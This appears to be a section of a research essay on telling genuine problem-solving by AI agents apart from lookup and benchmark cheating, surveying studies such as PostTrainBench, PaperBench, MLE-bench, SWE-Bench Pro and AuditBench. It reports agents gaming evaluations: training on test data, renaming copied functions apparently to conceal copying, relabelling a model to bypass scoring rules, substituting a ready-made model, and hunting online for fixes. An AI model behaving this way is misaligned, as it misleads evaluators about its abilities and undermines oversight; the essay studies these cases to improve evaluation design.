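A dataset stays held out only while the agent gets no feedback from it. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model's alignment score under Petri reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly this time, so Petri was no longer the independent check it had been before.

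Wen and colleagues had the same problem in their earlier study of agents that research weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the agents train a stronger model on those labels. The score is the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the stronger model does no better than the weak model and 1 if it matches a model trained on the true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

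Both figures come from test data whose labels the agents couldn't see. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, which let them keep whichever random variations happened to do well. The 0.97 therefore partly reflects fit to that test set.

To find out how much of the improvement was real, Wen and colleagues tried two methods the agents had developed for judging chat replies on mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code. A third trial, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's knowledge properly. These results look like ordinary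 research, where a method works under some conditions and not others.

Shortcuts also worked on Wen and colleagues' test sets of harder or different problems, presumably because the patterns they relied on were present there too. On the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. On the coding task, they worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups were more often correct.

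Choosing the most frequent answer is reasonable when most attempts are right. It would fail on problems so hard that most attempts are wrong, and those are the problems for which researchers want weak-to-strong supervision. A held-out case can be new to the agent and still be easy enough that most attempts are right, so the shortcut would still work. Held-out cases therefore have to differ from the test in the same ways the real work does.

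Some agents judged whether a program was correct by writing tests and running it. A software engineer would recommend this method, and it works on almost any program that a computer can run, published or not. But it bypasses both the weak teacher and the strong student, so the resulting score reflects a real ability but isn't evidence about weak-to-strong supervision. Even well-chosen new programs can't reveal this problem, because the method works on them too.

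### Research questions with no findings online

These alignment studies gave the agents a numerical score to improve, but much research has no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers that members of their team had co-written and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has changed beyond what a model can handle.

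Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web. They could read any published work, but the findings weren't available online. The agents then wrote papers, which the original authors graded as conference submissions. The persona paper got 2 out of 6 and the data-drift paper got 1, both clear rejections.

The reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled the ones they had started with. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within hours, and wrote papers about negative results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the data-drift paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work. AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms during the runs, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.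 Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents used prior knowledge competently but then failed honestly, abandoning attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Unlike most benchmark tasks, these questions had neither a published answer nor an automatic score. Either difference could explain why agents failed, so the failures don't show that agents solve published problems by lookup. To separate the effects, an experimenter could give agents equally open-ended questions with published answers, once with the relevant papers available and once without them.

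The study is also very small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring a paper, with no option to give up, may have pushed the agents towards negative results. They did see many of the same weaknesses when they gave the data-drift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The persona paper is now public, so its question is no longer a clean test for an agent that can search the web.

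### Sixty-eight open conjectures

Mathematicians can run a similar test with clearer grading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes First Proof, a project whose contributors supply problems they have already solved but never posted online. Expert referees grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. In the second round, seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. The contributors' solutions guarantee that every problem is solvable, but those solutions have to stay secret.

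A benchmark of open problems has no known solutions to keep secret. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, built their benchmark from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting that remained. Many have attracted decades of work, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than among the obscure problems that Aletheia attempted. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It has no internet access but can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

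Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, while the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none. Astra proved that the number of different primes dividing the pairwise sums of *n* whole numbers must grow faster than log *n*. It also disproved a conjecture by Erdős and two colleagues about colouring networks so that linked points have different colours. They had suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was very nearly two-colourable. Astra showed that three colours suffice for the whole network if the finite parts are close enough to two-colourable.

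Two successes in 68 could easily be luck. If Astra had the same 2-in-68 chance on every conjecture, an equally able model would score zero about 13% of the time:

(1 − 2/68)⁶⁸ ≈ 0.13

Luck is a poor explanation, however, because Astra disproved the colouring conjecture in all six attempts and proved the one about primes in all four, each time for less than $300. A model of equal ability would very probably have solved both. With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra settled three more conjectures, though the whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

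A failure here doesn't prove that an agent lacked the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a deep theorem that the prose could cite but nobody had yet written in Lean. An agent might find a correct argument but run out of money before it could write the required Lean version.

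A success also does not prove that an agent had an original idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea. An agent that applies an old theorem to an open conjecture still meets the criterion of transfer, because it has used prior knowledge in a case with no published answer.

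Open problems also reduce the need to restrict sources, because agents can't look up a solution until somebody posts one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark of unsolved problems in which agents have a web search tool.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated was trained on data from after June, so they could not have learned these solutions in training. For later models, Epoch AI proposes leaving out any conjecture solved before the model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest.

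Dropping all 17 conjectures removes the contamination but distorts the comparison. The 17 include both conjectures that Astra settled in the benchmark run, so if Epoch AI drops them for a new model, Astra's original score becomes zero out of 51. The new model would then look better if it solved just one. A fair comparison of two models needs conjectures that were open when both were tested, but it can't exclude a conjecture because the older model settled it. It would be simpler to use fresh problems chosen before either model attempts them.

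### How a particular answer came about

The best argument for transfer as a criterion is that a well-chosen held-out case can expose a shortcut nobody thought to forbid, without the evaluator having to guess at a motive. After their agents used tricks they had not foreseen, Wen and colleagues concluded that future studies should test agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets.

Some legitimate knowledge shouldn't be required to help with unsolved problems. Erdős's 1977 paper on Problem 333 can be worth finding even if it doesn't help with any open conjecture. The agent's ability to search should carry over, so the appropriate held-out case is another published answer that is hard to find, since an unsolved problem would test a different skill.

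Testing for transfer also requires a way to grade the new case. Lean can check a proof of an open conjecture, and a benchmark can count how often a model gives in to a user. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so results could look compelling while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. If the same error misleads the graders of the held-out case, the flawed result will seem to transfer.

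Even perfect grading leaves the history of a single answer open. Suppose that an agent can solve a share *p* of problems unaided, and that on a given test item it copies the recorded answer with probability *k*. If copying always succeeds and the agent otherwise works honestly, the chance that it copied a correct answer is

*k* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*p*)

Suppose trials on held-out problems show that an agent has a 0.40 chance, *p*, of solving a problem without copying. Let *k* be the chance that it copies the answer when one is on record. If *k* is 0.10, there is a 22% chance that the agent copied any given correct answer to a problem with a recorded answer. If *k* is 0.50, the chance is 71%. The agent's ability is the same in both cases. Held-out problems can't be used to estimate *k*, however many are tried, because they have no recorded answers to copy.

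In one run that Chen and colleagues excluded, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score and reached the top three on its leaderboard. The method was already effective, so it might well have passed every held-out check. The agent had gained its place by resubmitting, which was visible only in the record of submissions.

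## Disputed cases and the rules written for them

Benchmark designers have to decide what counts as cheating before an agent starts, without waiting for held-out trials, so they need a written rule that the agent can follow and a reviewer can apply. Their rules forbid quite different things.

### Barring sources that researchers normally use

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing code from scratch. The agents could browse the web, but each paper had a list of barred sites, including the original researchers' code and any other replication online. A simple program searched the logs for the barred addresses, and people checked the matches. Of 646 runs, 10 had used a barred source and were scored zero.

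This rule depends on what the task is meant to measure. The original code wasn't derived from the test, and a scientist replicating a paper would usually want to see it. Starace and colleagues treat its use as grounds for disqualification because they want to know whether an agent can build a complex experiment without it. CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, gives agents the code and asks them to reproduce the results with it.

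The program relies on a list of addresses, so it would miss a copy of the code on an unlisted site, and it can't detect code that a model remembers. Starace and colleagues thought memory was unlikely to matter in early 2025 because the papers were recent, but this protection weakens with every newer model. The people who provided the human baseline had to follow the same lists but could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so those tools may have given them remembered code too.

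Memory was a larger concern in an older benchmark, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Agents were not allowed to look at other people's solutions or write predictions from their own knowledge. They had to train a separate model to make the predictions.

Chan and colleagues checked for copying by comparing each agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks for the same competition, using software that ignores variable names. They disqualified submissions with similarity above 60%, but no medal-winning submission scored that high. A language model also read the logs and flagged 14.1% of one agent's medal-winning submissions as written by hand. Human reviewers found that all of these flags were false.

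The rule again follows the intent of the task, but it does not catch borrowed ideas. An agent that remembers how the winners approached a competition can write new code for the same approach, which Chan and colleagues admit is difficult to detect. They tested for it indirectly by rewriting all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder for a model to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is reassuring about GPT-4o but not about later models. It is also unclear whether using a remembered approach should count as cheating, since engineers study winning solutions to reuse them.

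### What contestants may share

Kaggle's human entrants have more freedom. Whether they can use external data depends on the competition, so a Packt guide advises them to check the rules each time. The guide also mentions reusing code that others have shared on the site. HeroX's listing for a Kaggle competition run by the trading firm Optiver includes the usual rule that entrants may not share code privately outside their team but may share it with everyone on the forums. An MLE-bench agent that read code shared this way would break the rules, although the human medallists it is measured against were free to read it.

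These rules are about fairness between contestants. One of the standard rules at DrivenData, another contest platform, allows external data if it is freely and publicly available to every participant under an open licence. In one contest, DrivenData also required entrants to share any external data or pre-trained models in the discussion forum.

Equal access does not prevent leakage. Anyone could browse Flickr during the Social Network Challenge, so a rule that required only public availability would not have stopped the winners from looking up the missing links. An entrant raised the same problem in CodaLab's *COVID-19 Retweet Prediction Challenge Forum* (2020). The contest allowed any dataset made public before it began, but such a dataset might contain tweets from the test set. All entrants would then have had an equal chance to look up the answers, so the ranking might still have been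 fair, but the scores would have been poor evidence of how well the entries could predict retweets of new tweets.

A complete ban on external data is hard to enforce. In the DrivenData forum thread *Can we use external data?*, an organiser promised to audit the winners' training code, and an entrant replied that a rule nobody can enforce is not a rule. That goes too far, because honest entrants can still learn from an unenforceable rule what the contest is meant to measure. But if the rule can't be enforced, a clean audit doesn't show that everyone complied.

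### Training on the test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a pure provenance rule. It gives an agent ten hours on one processor to train a small language model to do well on a particular benchmark. The agent has unrestricted internet access and can run the benchmark's scoring script as it works, but it may not train the model on the benchmark's test questions or answers. Another language model reads the agent's code afterwards. If it finds a breach, the run receives the untrained model's score.

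The reviewing model's instructions allow similar datasets that don't overlap with the test. If the model can't tell whether a dataset overlaps, it should treat the data as disallowed. The agent therefore has to show that its data doesn't overlap, which is unusual but sensible if the agent chose the data.

In an extended round of testing, Rank and colleagues recorded 23 contamination flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of a science benchmark ten times in its training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-scoring agent, had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case, it used a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval, the coding benchmark it was preparing for. An agent could do this by accident, and an earlier model, Opus 4.5, had guarded against it by discarding any exercise that defined a function with one of more than 70 HumanEval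 names. This check would miss a copied problem if its function name were slightly changed, and Opus 4.6 once changed names in this way.

The rule works least well when information about the test reaches the training data without any question being copied. Opus 4.6 studied which numbered test items its model had failed, then wrote new examples aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read a medical benchmark's evaluation files to learn its themes and marking criteria. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. Yet agents may run the scoring script during development, and the reviewing model's instructions allow them to view the questions. Competent engineers also study a model's errors, though normally on a separate set of practice questions. A designer who objects to agents studying errors on the test itself has to supply such a set, because an agent that sees its model's failures will almost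 inevitably learn from them.

PostTrainBench also forbids agents from submitting the developer's own finished version of the model, a rule unrelated to provenance. Those finished versions average 51.1% on the benchmarks, against 23.2% for the best agent, so anyone who only wanted a good small model would download one. Rank and colleagues forbid submitting one because they are testing whether agents can do the training.

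### "Specific to this task"

Poolside, a company that makes coding models, wrote its rule after a model in training improved suspiciously fast. Over one weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of bugs from real software projects, rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the test machines still held each project's later history, including the fix. After Poolside deleted the history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages.

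Poolside then added a sentence to the task telling agents not to cheat by using "online solutions or hints specific to this task" or by copying from the project's history. In early tests on a model especially prone to cheating, this reduced the cheating but did not end it.

The wording is better than a list of sites because it leaves documentation and general programming advice open and covers copies that nobody has found yet. It is also broader than Scale AI's definition, which covers only material derived from the test. In one task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent has to work out a player's moves from a video of the game Zork. GPT-5.4 searched for a written list of the commands used in that playthrough. Such a list would not be derived from the benchmark, but it would be specific to the task and would let the agent skip interpreting the video.

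However, some sources are more specific to a task than others. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to reproduce a program that draws an image by tracing rays of light. It searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a well-known short ray tracer, on its creator's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the task's solution was not a direct copy of it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating outright, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important part of software engineering. This seems right as long as the agent had to adapt what it found. If smallpt needed only trivial changes to pass, the score would be weak evidence that the agent can write such a program.

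Epoch AI prevents answer lookup in its *SWE-bench Verified* by restricting access, so it doesn't depend on a written rule that agents could misread. Agents have no network access, and the project's history stops at the date of the bug report. These restrictions also remove the documentation that a working programmer would consult.

### Six routes and four tests

None of these rules was written for an agent that has to discover a language model's hidden behaviour. The table applies four tests to the six routes by which such an agent could reach the answer. Each "yes" is a reason to classify the route as lookup. A "new case" is another model whose hidden behaviour nobody has published.

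| Route to the answer | Derived from the test? | Outside the task's intent? | Unavailable in real use? | Fails on a new case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Paper on an auditing technique | No | No | No | No |
| B. Survey of commonly planted behaviours | Some entries may be | Depends on the purpose | No | Only if the behaviour isn't listed |
| C. Designers' paper on this model | Yes | Usually | Yes, if nobody has found the fault | Yes |
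| D. File that holds the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E. Answer recalled from training | Usually | Usually | Yes, if nobody has found the fault | Yes |
| F. Earlier agent's report on this model | Yes | Depends on the purpose | No | Yes |

**The survey of planted behaviours (B).** Checking a list of likely faults is normal diagnosis, but a real model's fault might be on nobody's list. Suppose an agent finds the behaviour by investigation in a share *d* of runs, and otherwise fills its ten predictions with random entries from a survey of *n* behaviours that includes the right one. Its score is

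*d* + (1 − *d*) × 10/*n*

If *d* is 35.5%, AuditBench's figure for ordinary chat access, and a hypothetical survey covers 60 behaviours, the score is about 46%. The survey adds more than ten points without any improvement in auditing. An evaluator can estimate this effect by asking the agent for ten predictions before it has questioned the model.

The entries in a survey can come from different sources. Auditors knew about flattery long before AuditBench, but a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers is so peculiar that a compiler would probably include it only if they had taken it from a testbed.

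How to judge route B depends on whether the audits that the test represents also come with a list of likely faults. A company that screens models for known problems has such a list, so its evaluator should let the agent use the survey. An evaluator interested in unforeseen faults should plant behaviours that no survey contains. The survey can then stay available, because an agent that relies on it will fail. In both cases, an agent that uses the survey is only doing ordinary research.

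**The designers' own paper (C).** A careful auditor would read this paper, but reading it can raise a test score. AuditBench's table of behaviours is in effect a survey with 14 entries, and the formula with *n* = 14 gives the same agent a score of about 82%.

Whether an agent may use the AuditBench paper's table of behaviours depends on whether the test represents checking a model for publicly known faults or finding unknown ones. A company deciding whether to install a free model wants to check for known faults, so finding the paper is a success. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, which makes little sense unless the test is meant to represent finding unknown faults. For that purpose the table is an answer key, and using it is lookup. An agent may use the paper's comparison of auditing tools, because that is ordinary literature.

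**Recall from training (E).** An agent that remembers how deceptive models tend to answer is using memory well, because it can apply that knowledge to other models, much as a doctor can recognise a rare disease from its symptoms in more than one patient. If the agent instead remembers which behaviour the designers gave this model, its answer is correct but shows no skill in investigation. The same is true of a doctor who makes a diagnosis by remembering the patient's name from a published case report.

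An agent's prior knowledge invalidates its score only when the agent remembers the specific case being tested, and not even then if the evaluator set out to test what the agent already knows. The agent isn't at fault for such memories, since it can't choose what it was trained on and, as Li and colleagues found, can't reliably act as if it had forgotten. Asking the agent for predictions before it investigates would expose some of these memories, but not those that surface only when the model's replies trigger them. Planting new behaviours in the model after the agent's training ends is safer.

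**An earlier agent's report (F).** Auditors hand over their findings to colleagues all the time, and a report on the same model is exactly what a new auditor would want. But if the evaluator is measuring one agent, the report supplies another agent's success. Suppose two agents each have a 35.5% chance of finding a behaviour, independently of each other, and the second adopts every correct finding in the first one's report. The second agent's score is then

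1 − (1 − 0.355)² ≈ 0.58

This equals the 58% that AuditBench's agent achieved with the best added tool, although neither agent has become any better at auditing. The gain would be smaller in practice because some models are harder for every agent to audit, so real attempts would not be independent.

When an agent uses a report written by an earlier agent, the evaluator has to decide whether the score measures one agent or the whole succession of agents. If it measures the succession, the report is part of the work, and the fair comparison is with a single agent that has the same total budget. If it measures one agent, using the report's finding is lookup, but using its advice about how to question models is not. In both cases the evaluator has to trace the report's sources, because if the first agent opened the answer file, its report passes on the answer key.

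### Owning up to a lookup

An agent that uses a forbidden or doubtful source can admit it. Rank and colleagues describe a case in which Gemini 3 Pro admitted a different kind of trick in its final message. The agent had trained its model with one chat format and then realised that the scoring script would apply another. The rules forbade changes to the script and its templates, so the agent relabelled its model as a different type, which made the script choose another format.

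The best defence of such an agent is that cheating involves getting someone to believe that a result shows more than it does. An agent that writes "I copied this from the answer file" creates no false belief, and the evaluator can discard the item. It may also have had no better option, because PostTrainBench agents can't contact the user to ask for permission. Also, if evaluators punish admitted lookups as heavily as hidden ones, agents trained on the scores may learn to hide their lookups.

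However, admitting to a banned action doesn't make it allowed. A student who opens a textbook in a closed-book exam and says so on the paper has still broken the rule, and the examiner still can't use the answer to tell what the student knew. Some admissions also don't reach the people who rely on the score. After repeated failures, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model instead of training one and explained why in a code comment, which someone reading only the leaderboard wouldn't see.

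Disclosure should clear an agent only of deception. If no rule forbade the source and the agent admits the lookup where the evaluator will see it, the agent deserves little blame. If a rule did forbid the source, the agent still broke it, but this is less serious than when Opus 4.6 copied test problems and changed the function names, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying.

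An admitted lookup is hard to score. Giving it zero penalizes the agent for being honest, but leaving it out lets an agent drop difficult items by looking up the answers and confessing. An evaluator can avoid both problems by rerunning the item with the source blocked, as Anthropic did with some of its BrowseComp questions.

### Rules that nobody stated

Whether an agent can be blamed for breaking an unstated rule is harder to settle. Blame here means only that an evaluator would be right to trust the agent less, or that a developer would be right to penalise the behaviour in training, and doesn't imply that a language model has a conscience.

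People constantly blame each other for breaking unstated rules, and CheatBench holds agents to the same standard. Some agents can evidently meet it, since the instruction "Don't cheat!" removed most of Astra's cheating. An agent that follows only written rules would also be dangerous to use, because nobody can foresee everything it might do.

In the agent's defence, evaluators disagree about the rules. CORE-Bench provides the code that PaperBench bars, and Kaggle's entrants share solutions that MLE-bench forbids agents to read. An agent with web access that is told to get the highest score therefore has no established custom to follow. Evaluators could also easily remove the doubt by stating clear rules in the task prompt, which Hamin and Edelman recommend partly because it makes comparisons between models fairer. Adams and colleagues say that even where the sentence they added doesn't stop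 the cheating, it removes vague instructions as an excuse and allows them to penalise the agent fairly.

Each argument is right about different routes. An agent doesn't need a rule to know that it shouldn't copy from a file of recorded answers, so it can be blamed for route D even if no rule forbids it. Reading a survey, the designers' paper or a colleague's report is normal research, and an agent that does so without having been told not to has made a reasonable guess about what the evaluator wanted. The score may still be invalid. It is fairer to blame the agent if its reasoning shows that it expected the evaluator to object, or if it hid what it had done.

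A stated rule doesn't settle every case. PostTrainBench told agents not to train on test data, but one benchmark's test data is labeled "train" on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it. Agents of this kind had written about the need to avoid contamination, so this looks more like a careless mistake about the data than disregard for the rule, and a human engineer could easily make the same mistake.

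The same agent also broke a rule against generating training data with OpenAI's paid service. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted the ban and chose other data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service without mentioning the ban. Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. If so, the breach is mainly a fault in how the agent's software preserves its instructions, and a developer would do better to fix that than to penalise the model for disobedience.
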